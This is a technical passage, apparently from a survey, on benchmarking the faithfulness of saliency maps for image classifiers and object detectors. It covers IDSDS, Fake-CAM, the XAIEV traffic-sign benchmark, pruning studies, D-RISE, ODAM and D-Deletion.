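Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both the strange images and the telltale shapes by removing very little. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) divides an image into 16 square patches. First they train the network further on images of which half have one random patch blanked out. Then they blank out each patch of a test image in turn, record how far the raw score of the correct class falls, and compare these drops with the total importance the map gives to each patch:

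IDSDS = average over images of *r*(importance of each patch, drop for each patch)

Here *r* is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose there are four patches, with drops of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the map scores them 9, 2, 4 and 1. The map ranks the second and third patches in the wrong order, so *r* is 0.8.

The position of the blank patch does not depend on the image or the class, so it cannot reveal the answer. Every explanation method is tested on the same network. The score depends only on the order of the drops, so a change in the network's overall confidence does not affect it, and scores can be compared across networks.

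The extra training took about 7 hours for a ResNet-50 and raised its accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9%. On images without their most critical patch, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so part of the original loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with missing patches. The network being tested is again a modified version, but Hesse and colleagues found that its outputs and Grad-CAM maps stayed close to the original's.

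The method's main weakness is that it removes only one patch at a time. Like occlusion, it can therefore treat features that substitute for each other as unimportant. IDSDS in effect takes occlusion as the correct explanation, so an occlusion map computed with the same patches would get a perfect score by definition.

Among the methods that work on any network, integrated gradients with random noise as its reference image scored highest for ResNet-50, but only 0.25. It beat the version with a constant reference, even though that reference was identical to the value that replaced the removed pixels. In tests without the extra training, Grad-CAM and related methods had done better. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, reached 0.797. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so removing one patch at a time describes its behavior unusually well.

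Hesse and colleagues also used IDSDS to study how a network's design affects its explanations. Removing batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal responses using statistics from the training images, improved the score of every method they examined. A bias term is a constant that a unit adds whatever the input, so its contribution does not belong to any pixel. Removing the remaining bias terms raised the scores of almost all methods further. But accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% without batch normalization, and to 73.3% without either. Deeper networks also had lower scores, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get maps that are easier to trust.

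### Replacement value, patch size and class

Many published comparisons still use ordinary deletion curves, which leave several choices to the researcher. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that someone could exploit these choices to make a favored method win. In their example with handwritten digits, where lower scores are better, the plain gradient came first (20.23) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) last (25.19) when they replaced pixels with random noise. When they used a blur instead, LRP came first (19.31), ahead of the gradient (22.96). Both replacements are common in the literature.

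*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested the replacement value on breast MRI scans by computing deletion scores for one vision transformer while changing only what replaced the removed patches. The results help us understand the metric, but they do not tell us which explanation method to use on a train, because the task is medical and the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. "Black" and "white" were values outside the range of the scans, and "darkest value" was the lowest value in each scan. Attention masking leaves the image unchanged and excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations.

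| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights. With black patches, all four methods scored about the same as a random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, they all did clearly better than random. A researcher who tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the methods worked.

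The study also stresses that the ranking of methods changes with what replaces the removed pixels. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, because they differ by at most 0.010 in any column and their confidence intervals overlap. The gap to the random ranking changes much more.

Attention masking is possible because a transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this represents missing information more naturally than blacking out pixels. Ordinary convolutional networks can't use attention masking because they need a value for every pixel. Even for a transformer, an incomplete set of patches may be out of distribution if the model was trained only on complete sets.

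The choice of class also had a large effect. Some attention-based methods produce one map for the whole image, while Grad-CAM produces one for each class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's map for a particular class scored 0.336, well ahead of two methods that use attention alone (0.407 and 0.413). Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes worsened its score to 0.475, behind both. Part of its lead therefore came from using the map for a specific class, though the averaged version also treats negative gradients differently, which may explain some of the change.

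The breast MRI study identifies patch size as another sensitive choice but does not vary it. Hesse and colleagues tested 4, 16 and 64 patches and found similar rankings of methods. However, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did slightly better with fewer patches. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to separate them. For deletion curves, Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that removing only a few pixels at a time can cause erratic outputs, while removing large patches gives a curve with too few points to compare.

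### Fake-CAM

A simple way to check a metric is to give it a map that explains nothing. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built one called Fake-CAM. It gives every pixel an importance of 1, except the top left pixel, which gets 0. The map is the same for every image, network and class.

Fake-CAM was tested on two popular metrics that multiply the image by the map and run the network on the result. Average Drop is the average percentage of confidence lost, counting any gain as zero. Average Increase is the share of images for which confidence rises. Multiplying by Fake-CAM changes a single corner pixel, so confidence barely drops, and tiny random changes raise it for nearly half of the images. The table gives results for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with all scores in percent.

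| Network and map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| VGG-16, Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |

Fake-CAM easily won on the first two metrics. It scored poorly on deletion with both networks, but on VGG-16 it beat Grad-CAM on insertion. Nearly all pixels in its map have the same score, so the order in which the insertion test restored them did not depend on the network.

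Poppi and colleagues responded by combining Average Drop with two other measures, complexity and coherency. Complexity is lower when a map highlights less of the image, and coherency is higher when the method gives a similar map for the masked image. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three, each expressed so that higher is better. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM highlights almost the whole image, which makes its complexity term close to zero, so its ADCC was only 0.01%.

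But HalfCAM, a slightly different map built by Domeniconi and colleagues, defeats this score as well. It gives every pixel 0.5 except for one with 0 and one with 1. Multiplying the image by this map darkens it but leaves everything visible. If the network loses 10% of its confidence and coherency is perfect, ADCC is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73, about what Poppi and colleagues reported for real methods. In tests on four networks, HalfCAM did about as well as real maps on both Average Drop and ADCC but scored low on ROAD. On two synthetic datasets with known answers, Average Drop agreed least with those answers of the metrics Domeniconi and colleagues compared.

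Researchers have been slow to drop these metrics. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better evaluation, but still relies on ADCC and the metric that Poppi and colleagues call Average Increase.

A high rank on one removal metric can therefore come from covering most of the image, from being blurry, or from using the same replacement value as the test. Random rankings, edge detectors and constant maps are easy-to-run controls for these effects, and a benchmark should report their scores next to those of the real methods. Wickstrøm and colleagues also suggest ranking methods across many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to pick a favorable replacement value, but it cannot correct a flaw that all the settings share. A second metric with different weaknesses is a better check, although metrics often disagree about which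 method is best.

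## A traffic-sign benchmark from start to finish

Most removal tests have to replace the removed pixels with some other value, and the ranking of explanation methods depends on which value is chosen. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) confirmed this for more than 15 methods. Knoll, Ullrich and colleagues at TU Dresden avoid this choice in the traffic-sign benchmark *XAIEV*. They paste signs onto street scenes and keep a copy of each scene without its sign, so they can remove part of a sign by restoring the scene behind it.

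The benchmark has four steps: train the networks, compute saliency maps, make altered test images, and measure how accurately the networks classify them. PyPI's *Framework for the Evaluation of XAI Algorithms (XAIEV)* documents free software that runs each step with one command.

### Pasted signs

Knoll and colleagues randomly chose 9,500 Google Street View images and cropped them to 512 × 512 pixels. They took 500 photographs of signs in each of 19 classes from a German benchmark. They cut out each sign along its outline and pasted it at a random position on one of the scenes. Each class has 450 images for training and 50 for testing, for a total of 950 test images. A mask records the position of every sign.

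The sign's position and the scene are random, so neither carries information about the class. A network that classifies nearly all test images correctly must therefore use the sign. But it may need only part of the sign, such as the number in a speed limit, so the mask shows which region contains the relevant pixels but not which pixels in that region the network uses.

The group had noticed in earlier work that saliency maps looked convincing for photographs of lighthouses and windmills, but less so for dining rooms and deserts, where the relevant features are spread over the whole image. With a traffic sign, these features are confined to a small area. However, random scenes remove the links between signs and surroundings that exist on real roads, so the benchmark cannot show whether a map would reveal that a network recognizes deer warnings by the forest around them.

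### SimpleCNN and three standard networks

Three of the four networks are well-known designs. VGG16 is a plain stack of convolutional and pooling layers. ResNet50 adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. ConvNeXt-Tiny updates the ResNet design with larger filters and other ideas from vision transformers.

Knoll and colleagues designed the fourth, SimpleCNN, to see how explanation methods behave on basic building blocks. It has only four convolutional layers:

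1. Filters of 7 × 7 pixels, applied at every second pixel, produce 32 channels.
2. Filters of 3 × 3 produce 64 channels. A pooling layer then keeps only the strongest response in each small square, which leaves a grid of 55 × 55 cells.
3. Filters of 3 × 3 produce 128 channels.
4. Filters of 3 × 3 produce 256 channels.

The network then averages each channel over the whole image and computes each of the 19 class scores as a weighted sum of these averages. These layers have about 400,000 weights, compared with well over 100 million in VGG16.

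A bad Grad-CAM map from SimpleCNN cannot be blamed on either of two common causes, a coarse grid or cells that respond to distant parts of the image. SimpleCNN's last layer has far more cells than the usual 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, and with ordinary 2 × 2 pooling, each of those cells depends on only 29 × 29 pixels of the input.

Grad-CAM's arithmetic is also exact for this network. The gradient of a class score with respect to a channel is the network's weight for that channel divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM's cells therefore add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before it sets negative values to zero.

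All four networks learned the task well. SimpleCNN classified 98.9% of the test images correctly, VGG16 99.3%, ResNet50 98.6% and ConvNeXt-Tiny 97.7%.

### Removing and revealing the sign

For each saliency map, the software selects the highest-ranked 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of the image's pixels. At each threshold *T*, it makes two new images. The occlusion image is the test image with the selected pixels replaced by the matching pixels from the original scene. The revelation image is the original scene with only the selected pixels taken from the test image. Four networks and four explanation methods give 16 combinations, each with one accuracy curve for occlusion and one for revelation.

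The test image and the original scene are identical outside the sign, so swapping pixels there changes nothing. A map that marks the road beside the sign loses points only because it uses up part of its 10%. This favors maps that cover the whole sign with one broad patch, even if the patch extends well beyond it.

Knoll and colleagues had to adapt some of the methods. For LIME, they kept only the highest-scoring segment and smoothed its edges. For PRISM, they subtracted the gray base color and took the strongest of the three color channels at each pixel. The scores below apply to these versions.

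### The Accuracy-Sensitivity Quotient

The Accuracy-Sensitivity Quotient (ASQ) combines the two curves into one number. Each curve lies in a rectangle that runs from *T* = 0 to *T* = 10%. The top of the rectangle is the network's accuracy on unaltered test images, and the bottom is the accuracy of random guessing, 1/19. The curve divides the rectangle into two areas:

ASQ = ½ × [*A*oc1 / (*A*oc1 + *A*oc2) + *A*re1 / (*A*re1 + *A*re2)]

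*A*oc1, the area above the occlusion curve, represents accuracy lost, and *A*oc2 is the area below that curve. *A*re1, the area below the revelation curve, represents accuracy gained, and *A*re2 is the area above that curve.

For SimpleCNN, the rectangle is 0.989 − 0.053 = 0.936 high and 0.10 wide, so its area is 0.0936. The paper shows the curves only as graphs, but it gives Grad-CAM's score on this network as 0.85 and notes that the two curves usually mirror each other. *A*oc1 and *A*re1 must then both be about 0.0796:

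ASQ = ½ × (0.0796 / 0.0936 + 0.0796 / 0.0936) = 0.85

Dividing 0.0796 by the width of 0.10 gives an average change in accuracy of about 80 percentage points. Averaged over the thresholds, SimpleCNN's accuracy was therefore about 19% with the important pixels removed and 85% with only those pixels restored.

If the top 10% of a map lies entirely off the sign, occluding that region leaves accuracy unchanged, and revealing only that region leaves the network guessing. The ASQ is then about zero, so a score of 0.5 is not chance level.

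Using both curves also helps when comparing networks. Suppose a map's ranking includes more of the sign at a steady rate until it includes all of it at *T* = 4%. A network that needs half of the sign to be visible fails at 2% in the occlusion test and recovers at 2% in the revelation test, so both halves of the formula are 0.8. A more fragile network that needs 90% of the sign fails at 0.4% and recovers at 3.6%, which gives 0.96 and 0.64. The ASQ is 0.80 in both cases, whereas occlusion alone would have made the map look better on the fragile network.

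### One method, very different scores

| Method | SimpleCNN | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| PRISM | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on three networks and last on the fourth. A plain average over the four networks would not show this and would rank XRAI first with 0.67, ahead of LIME (0.66) and Grad-CAM (0.65). Knoll and colleagues conclude that how well an explanation method performs depends strongly on the network.

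Grad-CAM and PRISM, whose scores vary most, both use the last convolutional layer. LIME and XRAI divide the image into segments by color, and a pasted sign with a sharp edge is easy to separate from its surroundings. Their steady scores may therefore be partly due to how the images are made.

PRISM's lowest score was on SimpleCNN, the simplest network. PRISM ignores the class, and after only four layers many filters probably still respond to windows, trees and road markings, so those responses would dominate the map. Without SimpleCNN in the benchmark, PRISM would have looked mediocre on average, and its reliance on the network to filter out the rest of the scene first would have been less clear.

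Grad-CAM's failure on ConvNeXt-Tiny is harder to explain. The network must be using the signs, because it could not reach 97.7% otherwise. The architecture alone doesn't explain the failure either, since Sielemann and colleagues found that Grad-CAM put 69% to 84% of its positive importance on the sign for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Knoll and colleagues report in a footnote that the score improved drastically when they trained the network without LayerScale, a technique that multiplies the output of each block by learned factors. Whether Grad-CAM finds the sign can therefore depend on a training detail that a safety assessor might never hear about.

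One weakness of XRAI was that restoring more than about 5% of the pixels in the revelation test hardly raised accuracy any further. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov et al., 2019) ranked the method slightly ahead of Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, including with ResNet50, but here Grad-CAM leads by 0.13 on the same architecture.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Knoll and colleagues trained only one network of each type and used only one setting for each method. They present the study as a demonstration of the benchmark and say that a proper comparison of the methods would have to vary both the networks and the settings.

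### Pruned networks on LISA and GTSRB

If explanations depend so much on the network, a developer could try to improve them by changing the network. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, usually so that a network runs faster or fits on a vehicle's hardware. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pruning also improves saliency maps by making the network rely on fewer features.

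They trained VGG-16 on the American LISA signs and the German GTSRB signs, and ResNet-18 on LISA. They pruned the networks in three ways:

- L1 pruning removed the smallest weights within each layer, 19% in total.
- Global pruning removed the smallest 20% of weights in the whole network.
- Layered pruning removed entire filters or units, for a total of 10%.

The researchers pruned some networks before training and others afterward, with or without 50 further rounds of training (fine-tuning). They compared these with an unpruned network and an adversarially trained one, which learns from images altered to mislead it. They then computed maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

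The first metric was the Gini index, which measures how unevenly a map distributes its importance. With the absolute scores of *d* pixels sorted from smallest to largest,

*G* = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (score *k* / total) × (*d* − *k* + 0.5) / *d*

Four equal scores give 0, while scores of 0, 1, 2 and 7 give 0.55. The index doesn't measure where the important pixels are, so a map concentrated on a lamppost can score as well as one concentrated on the sign.

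The table shows the results for VGG-16 on LISA. The last three columns give the change in the Gini index compared with the unpruned network.

| Network | Accuracy | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97.6% | – | – | – |
| Adversarially trained | 97.5% | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| L1, before training | 94.5% | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Global, before training | 93.9% | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
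| Layered, before training | 91.3% | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| L1, after training, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Global, after training, fine-tuned | 95.4% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Layered, after training, fine-tuned | 94.9% | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pruning did not make the maps more concentrated, and pruning before training made them less so. On GTSRB, the index changed by between −0.04 and zero for pruned networks. Suwal and colleagues argue that the index doesn't capture an improvement visible in their example images, where the maps of pruned networks follow the outline of a pedestrian more clearly. But they also warn that judgments by eye are biased, and an edge detector also produces clear outlines.

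The second metric was ROAD, the removal test that fills in removed pixels using their neighbors. On LISA, accuracy fell faster for most pruned versions of VGG-16 than for the unpruned one, especially over the first 40% of pixels removed. Accuracy for the unpruned ResNet-18 stayed almost flat. On GTSRB, the accuracy curves of pruned and unpruned networks overlapped, so the claimed gain in faithfulness appeared only on LISA.

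### Better maps or a more fragile network

A faster fall in accuracy can come from a better ranking of the pixels or from a network that tolerates missing pixels less well. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, separate the two with a pair of linear models. Each has four inputs, all set to 1, and an output of 1:

Model 1: 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄

Model 2: 0.0*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄

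Each weight is exactly what its input contributes, so the correct explanation is obvious. Removing model 1's inputs one by one, from most to least important, lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for model 2 is 0.90. Both explanations are perfectly correct, but the second scores higher because model 2's output depends mostly on one input.

Edin and colleagues found the same problem in real text classifiers, where the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score between the worst and best values that any removal order can produce. Rescaling often changed which network appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of methods within one network.

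Suwal and colleagues compared unscaled curves across networks, so their result does not show that pruning made the maps more faithful. The pruned networks may rely on fewer pixels, as the hypothesis predicts, or they may just be more easily disturbed by pixel removal. The unpruned ResNet-18's curve may be flat because its maps are poor, or because the network can recognize a sign from whatever remains after ROAD has filled the gaps. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would help to tell these cases apart, as would a revelation test like the one in XAIEV.

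A companion study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), pruned up to 70% of a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of everyday photographs. Accuracy differed less in this study, staying between 83% and 86%. The plain gradient scored best on ROAD at 20% pruning, but integrated gradients scored best at 50% to 70%. At those higher levels, the integrated gradients maps looked noisier, and the visual concepts extracted from the network had become mixed with unrelated textures. The best amount of pruning therefore depends on the explanation method and the metric.

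Heavy pruning can also destroy explanations. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) removed up to 95% of the weights from networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions. When they removed the smallest weights without retraining, Grad-CAM maps stayed similar at low levels of pruning, then collapsed along with accuracy. At 95%, at least 99% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, although the last layer still responded to the images. Networks pruned by SNIP, which keeps the weights that most influence the training error, degraded much less, but they were also trained after pruning.

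Choosing a smaller architecture from the start does not reliably help either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million weights on X-rays and pet photographs. Smaller networks often matched or beat larger ones on localization metrics, but size did not consistently predict the score.

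## Object detectors and segmentation networks

Most of the networks discussed so far assign one label to the whole image. A detector instead outputs many labeled boxes, and an assessor usually wants an explanation for one of them, such as the box around a child on the track. For both detectors and segmentation networks, an explanation method needs a precise definition of the output it explains.

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, found that the average monthly number of Google Scholar results mentioning both explainable AI and object detection rose from about 89 in 2022 to about 376 in early 2025. They still consider research on explaining detectors scarce.

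### Why classifier methods fall short

A detector such as the one-stage YOLO or the two-stage Faster R-CNN first generates many candidate boxes, called proposals. It discards those with low confidence and then applies non-maximum suppression, which deletes any box that overlaps strongly with a more confident one.

Methods that cover parts of the image, such as occlusion and RISE, record how a single number changes. When they cover part of a pedestrian, the detector's box may shift, shrink, lose confidence or disappear, and new boxes may appear elsewhere. The method then needs rules for choosing which of the resulting boxes to compare with the original and for combining changes in position, class and confidence into one number.

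*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) explains that Grad-CAM cannot separate two people in the same image because it gives each channel a single weight. The Grad-CAM map therefore highlights both people, whichever detection box it is supposed to explain.

### D-RISE

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to detectors. Their method, D-RISE, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

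1. Choose a target, which consists of a box and a class.
2. Generate random masks. Each starts as a small grid, such as 16 × 16 cells, in which every cell is visible with a probability of 0.5. The method enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount.
3. Run the detector on each masked image and collect its proposals.
4. Compare every proposal with the target. The highest similarity becomes the weight of that mask.
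5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up the results.

The similarity has three factors:

*s*(target, proposal) = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object at all. Detectors without such a score omit this factor. Class similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities *P* and *Q*, which is *P* · *Q* / (|*P*| |*Q*|). The weight of mask *i* and the final map are then

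*w*ᵢ = maxⱼ *s*(target, proposal *j*)

map = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*M*ᵢ

Suppose the target D-RISE is explaining is a box labeled "person". In one masked image, a proposal has an IoU of 0.7 with the target, an objectness of 0.9, and probabilities of 0.8 for "person" and 0.2 for "cyclist". The target's probabilities are 1 and 0, so the class similarity is 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97. The overall similarity is 0.7 × 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.61. A confident box around another person would score zero if it did not overlap with the target. Because D-RISE multiplies the three factors, its map cannot show whether a region matters for the class or for the position of the box.

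With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The same detector runs can be used to explain every target in the image. With YOLOv3 on COCO images, the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object's box for 97% of D-RISE maps, compared with 73% for the plain gradient and 52% for Grad-CAM. D-RISE had a much smaller lead on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.044 compared with 0.046 for the gradient and 0.076 for Grad-CAM.

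Some maps showed that detectors use pixels outside the bounding box. For sinks, the important region was often above the box, where the tap is, because COCO's annotators did not count the tap as part of the sink.

Petsiuk and colleagues also planted a shortcut by putting a blue dot on the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant in YOLOv3's training images. When they moved the dot away from the hydrant, the detector sometimes detected a hydrant in the background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. When they moved the dot inside the box, the predicted box became narrower. As with the yellow note on stop signs, the changed output is evidence of the shortcut even without the D-RISE map. But they show only a few examples, and no maps from a detector trained without dots.

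### ODAM

ODAM, the method of Zhao and Chan, uses gradients and is much faster. It keeps a separate weight for every cell of every channel:

map = max(0, Σₖ *w*ᵏ ∘ *A*ᵏ)

*A*ᵏ is channel *k*, ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and *w*ᵏ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that channel, slightly smoothed. Suppose a channel has the value 4 at two people, one between the rails and one on the platform. For the box around the person between the rails, the gradient is 0.5 at that person and 0 at the other, so ODAM scores them 2 and 0. Grad-CAM would first average the gradient across the channel, so it would score them equally.

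ODAM can explain the class score and each box coordinate separately, so a map can show why a box ends where it does. Each map takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 3 minutes for D-RISE with 5,000 masks on the same detector. However, ODAM needs access to the detector's internal calculations, and in crowds its maps can still highlight neighboring people.

### D-Deletion

An ordinary deletion curve tracks the confidence in a class, which causes trouble when an image contains several objects of that class. If a test removes every important pixel of one worker, the detector may still report "person" with high confidence because another worker stands nearby. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, therefore defined D-Deletion, which counts only boxes in the right place:

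D-Deletion = area under the curve of maxⱼ [confidence *j* × (class *j* = target class) × (IoU *j* > γ)]

The expressions in parentheses are 1 if true and 0 if false, and γ is a fixed threshold. As with ordinary deletion, lower scores are better.

Andres and colleagues tested D-Deletion with the detector YOLOv8 on photographs of a robot assembling battery kits. For single batteries, ordinary deletion gave poor scores of 0.77 for RISE and 0.62 for D-RISE because other batteries in the same image remained visible. D-Deletion separated the methods clearly, with 0.44 for RISE and 0.03 for D-RISE.

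The methods scored closer together on the second dataset, which has at most one person and one robotic gripper per image. D-Deletion was 0.044 for D-RISE, 0.048 for LIME and 0.065 for RISE. LIME did better than D-RISE on people (0.063 versus 0.082) and worse on the small gripper (0.032 versus 0.006), probably because its image segments suit large objects.

These results are suggestive at best, because the battery dataset has only seven images and the other comparison used 18 test images. For the batteries, Andres and colleagues report an average of 0.034 for D-RISE in one table and 0.043 in another, for what appears to be the same setting. Their own method, D-MFPP, which covers image segments instead of grid cells, also scored 0.043. The discrepancy between the tables is therefore far larger than the difference between the two methods.

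### Quality against computing time

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three methods on more images and two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN. D-CLOSE is related to D-RISE and masks segments of several sizes. G-CAME is related to Grad-CAM and uses a bell-shaped weighting to concentrate the map around the detected object. The table shows the results on COCO. "Insertion minus deletion" is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better.

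| Detector | Method | Insertion minus deletion | Top pixel on object | Importance inside box | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | D-CLOSE | 0.881 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 70.1 |
| YOLOX | D-RISE | 0.769 | 86.6% | 18.5% | 98.7 |
| YOLOX | G-CAME | 0.644 | 94.3% | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | D-CLOSE | 0.863 | 88.5% | 36.1% | 71.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | D-RISE | 0.715 | 84.1% | 20.7% | 99.1 |
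| Faster R-CNN | G-CAME | 0.549 | 96.1% | 70.1% | 0.5 |

Generating a thousand maps for YOLOX would take about 27 hours with D-RISE and 7 minutes with G-CAME, but the slower methods had better removal scores. On a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, the methods ranked in the same order on the combined score, but D-CLOSE barely beat D-RISE with YOLOX (0.676 to 0.672), and D-RISE had the better deletion score.

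The trade-off between localization and removal scores is real, but the methods' designs exaggerate it. G-CAME weights importance toward the detected object regardless of which parts of the image the detector uses, which guarantees some of its lead in localization. D-CLOSE and D-RISE have a similar built-in advantage on removal scores, as RISE does for classifiers.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured concentration by dividing a map's highest score by its average score. G-CAME had the lowest value (2.84 for YOLOX on COCO), which they interpret as a sign of diffuse maps. This is hard to reconcile with 67% of the importance lying inside the box, because at a ratio of 2.84 the box would have to cover roughly a quarter of the image or more, and most objects in COCO are smaller than that.

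### Scoring the class and the box separately

*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark, measures class and position separately. It computes five explanation maps per detection, one for the class and one for each of the four box coordinates. As it removes or restores pixels, it tracks seven quantities: the class probability, the IoU with the original box, the distance the box moves, the box's width and height, and the horizontal and vertical position of its top left corner.

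The benchmark measures each effect in two settings. The single-box setting tracks the same output unit throughout, even if the detector would no longer report its box. The realistic setting uses the final list of detections and requires a box of the same class with an IoU above 0.9. If there is none, the class probability counts as zero. Removing and restoring are scored separately for each of the seven effects in both settings, which gives 28 scores.

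Padmanabhan and colleagues applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each to three detectors. Integrated gradients came last on all three, although it had done best on the hand-written image network described earlier. No method was best at explaining both class and box across the detectors.

The overall order of the methods depends on the rule for combining scores. Each method's ranks on eight of the scores are added up, and the lowest sum should win. For Faster R-CNN, the published table puts guided backpropagation first, although its ranks add up to 15 and those of smoothed guided backpropagation add up to 13. By the stated rule, the smoothed version wins on two of the three detectors instead of one. The smoothed versions of the methods were also the most popular in a survey of 52 people, but popularity is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

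### An audit on two pedestrian datasets

None of these comparisons tests whether a faithfulness score obtained in one place holds in another. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, October 2026) examined this using the road datasets PIE and JAAD. It used the same detector for both, a small version of YOLOv8 called YOLOv8s, trained on COCO with no further training.

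Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 annotated pedestrians at least 30 pixels tall from each of two datasets, PIE and JAAD. The detector found 4,386 of them in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD, where a box counted as a hit if its IoU was at least 0.5. Florez-Zela divided each dataset's hits into three equal groups by confidence and drew 100 from each group, for 300 detections per dataset.

The audit computed each map on a crop about three times as wide and three times as high as the pedestrian's box, because on the full frame most steps of the removal test would remove background. It used two methods, D-RISE and Eigen-CAM. D-RISE used 2,000 masks with a grid of 8 × 8 cells and ran five times with different random masks. Eigen-CAM produces maps that do not depend on the class.

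The detector's response to an altered crop is

*f* = max over person boxes [IoU with target box × confidence]

The audit's version of D-Deletion blacks out the most important pixels in 25 steps and averages *f* over the removed range. The IoU itself is a factor in the score, so the score falls gradually as the box drifts away from the pedestrian. The detection strength, *f*₀, is the value of *f* before any removal. The text gives the maximum removed share as 0.5 of the crop, but the parameter table gives 0.3. Both datasets and both methods presumably had the same limit, so this should not affect the comparisons much, but reproducing the absolute scores requires checking the code.

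### A score that depends on detection strength

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that D-RISE explains uncertain detections best. The table's last column shows the average D-Deletion divided by the average strength.

| Dataset | Confidence group | D-Deletion | Detection strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.25 |
| PIE | Middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.22 |
| PIE | High | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.27 |
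| JAAD | Low | 0.039 | 0.229 | 0.17 |
| JAAD | Middle | 0.063 | 0.434 | 0.15 |
| JAAD | High | 0.161 | 0.742 | 0.22 |

The rank correlation between D-Deletion and detection strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Like the ordinary deletion score, D-Deletion scales with the initial response. If *r* is the curve as a share of its starting value, then

D-Deletion = *f*₀ × area under *r*

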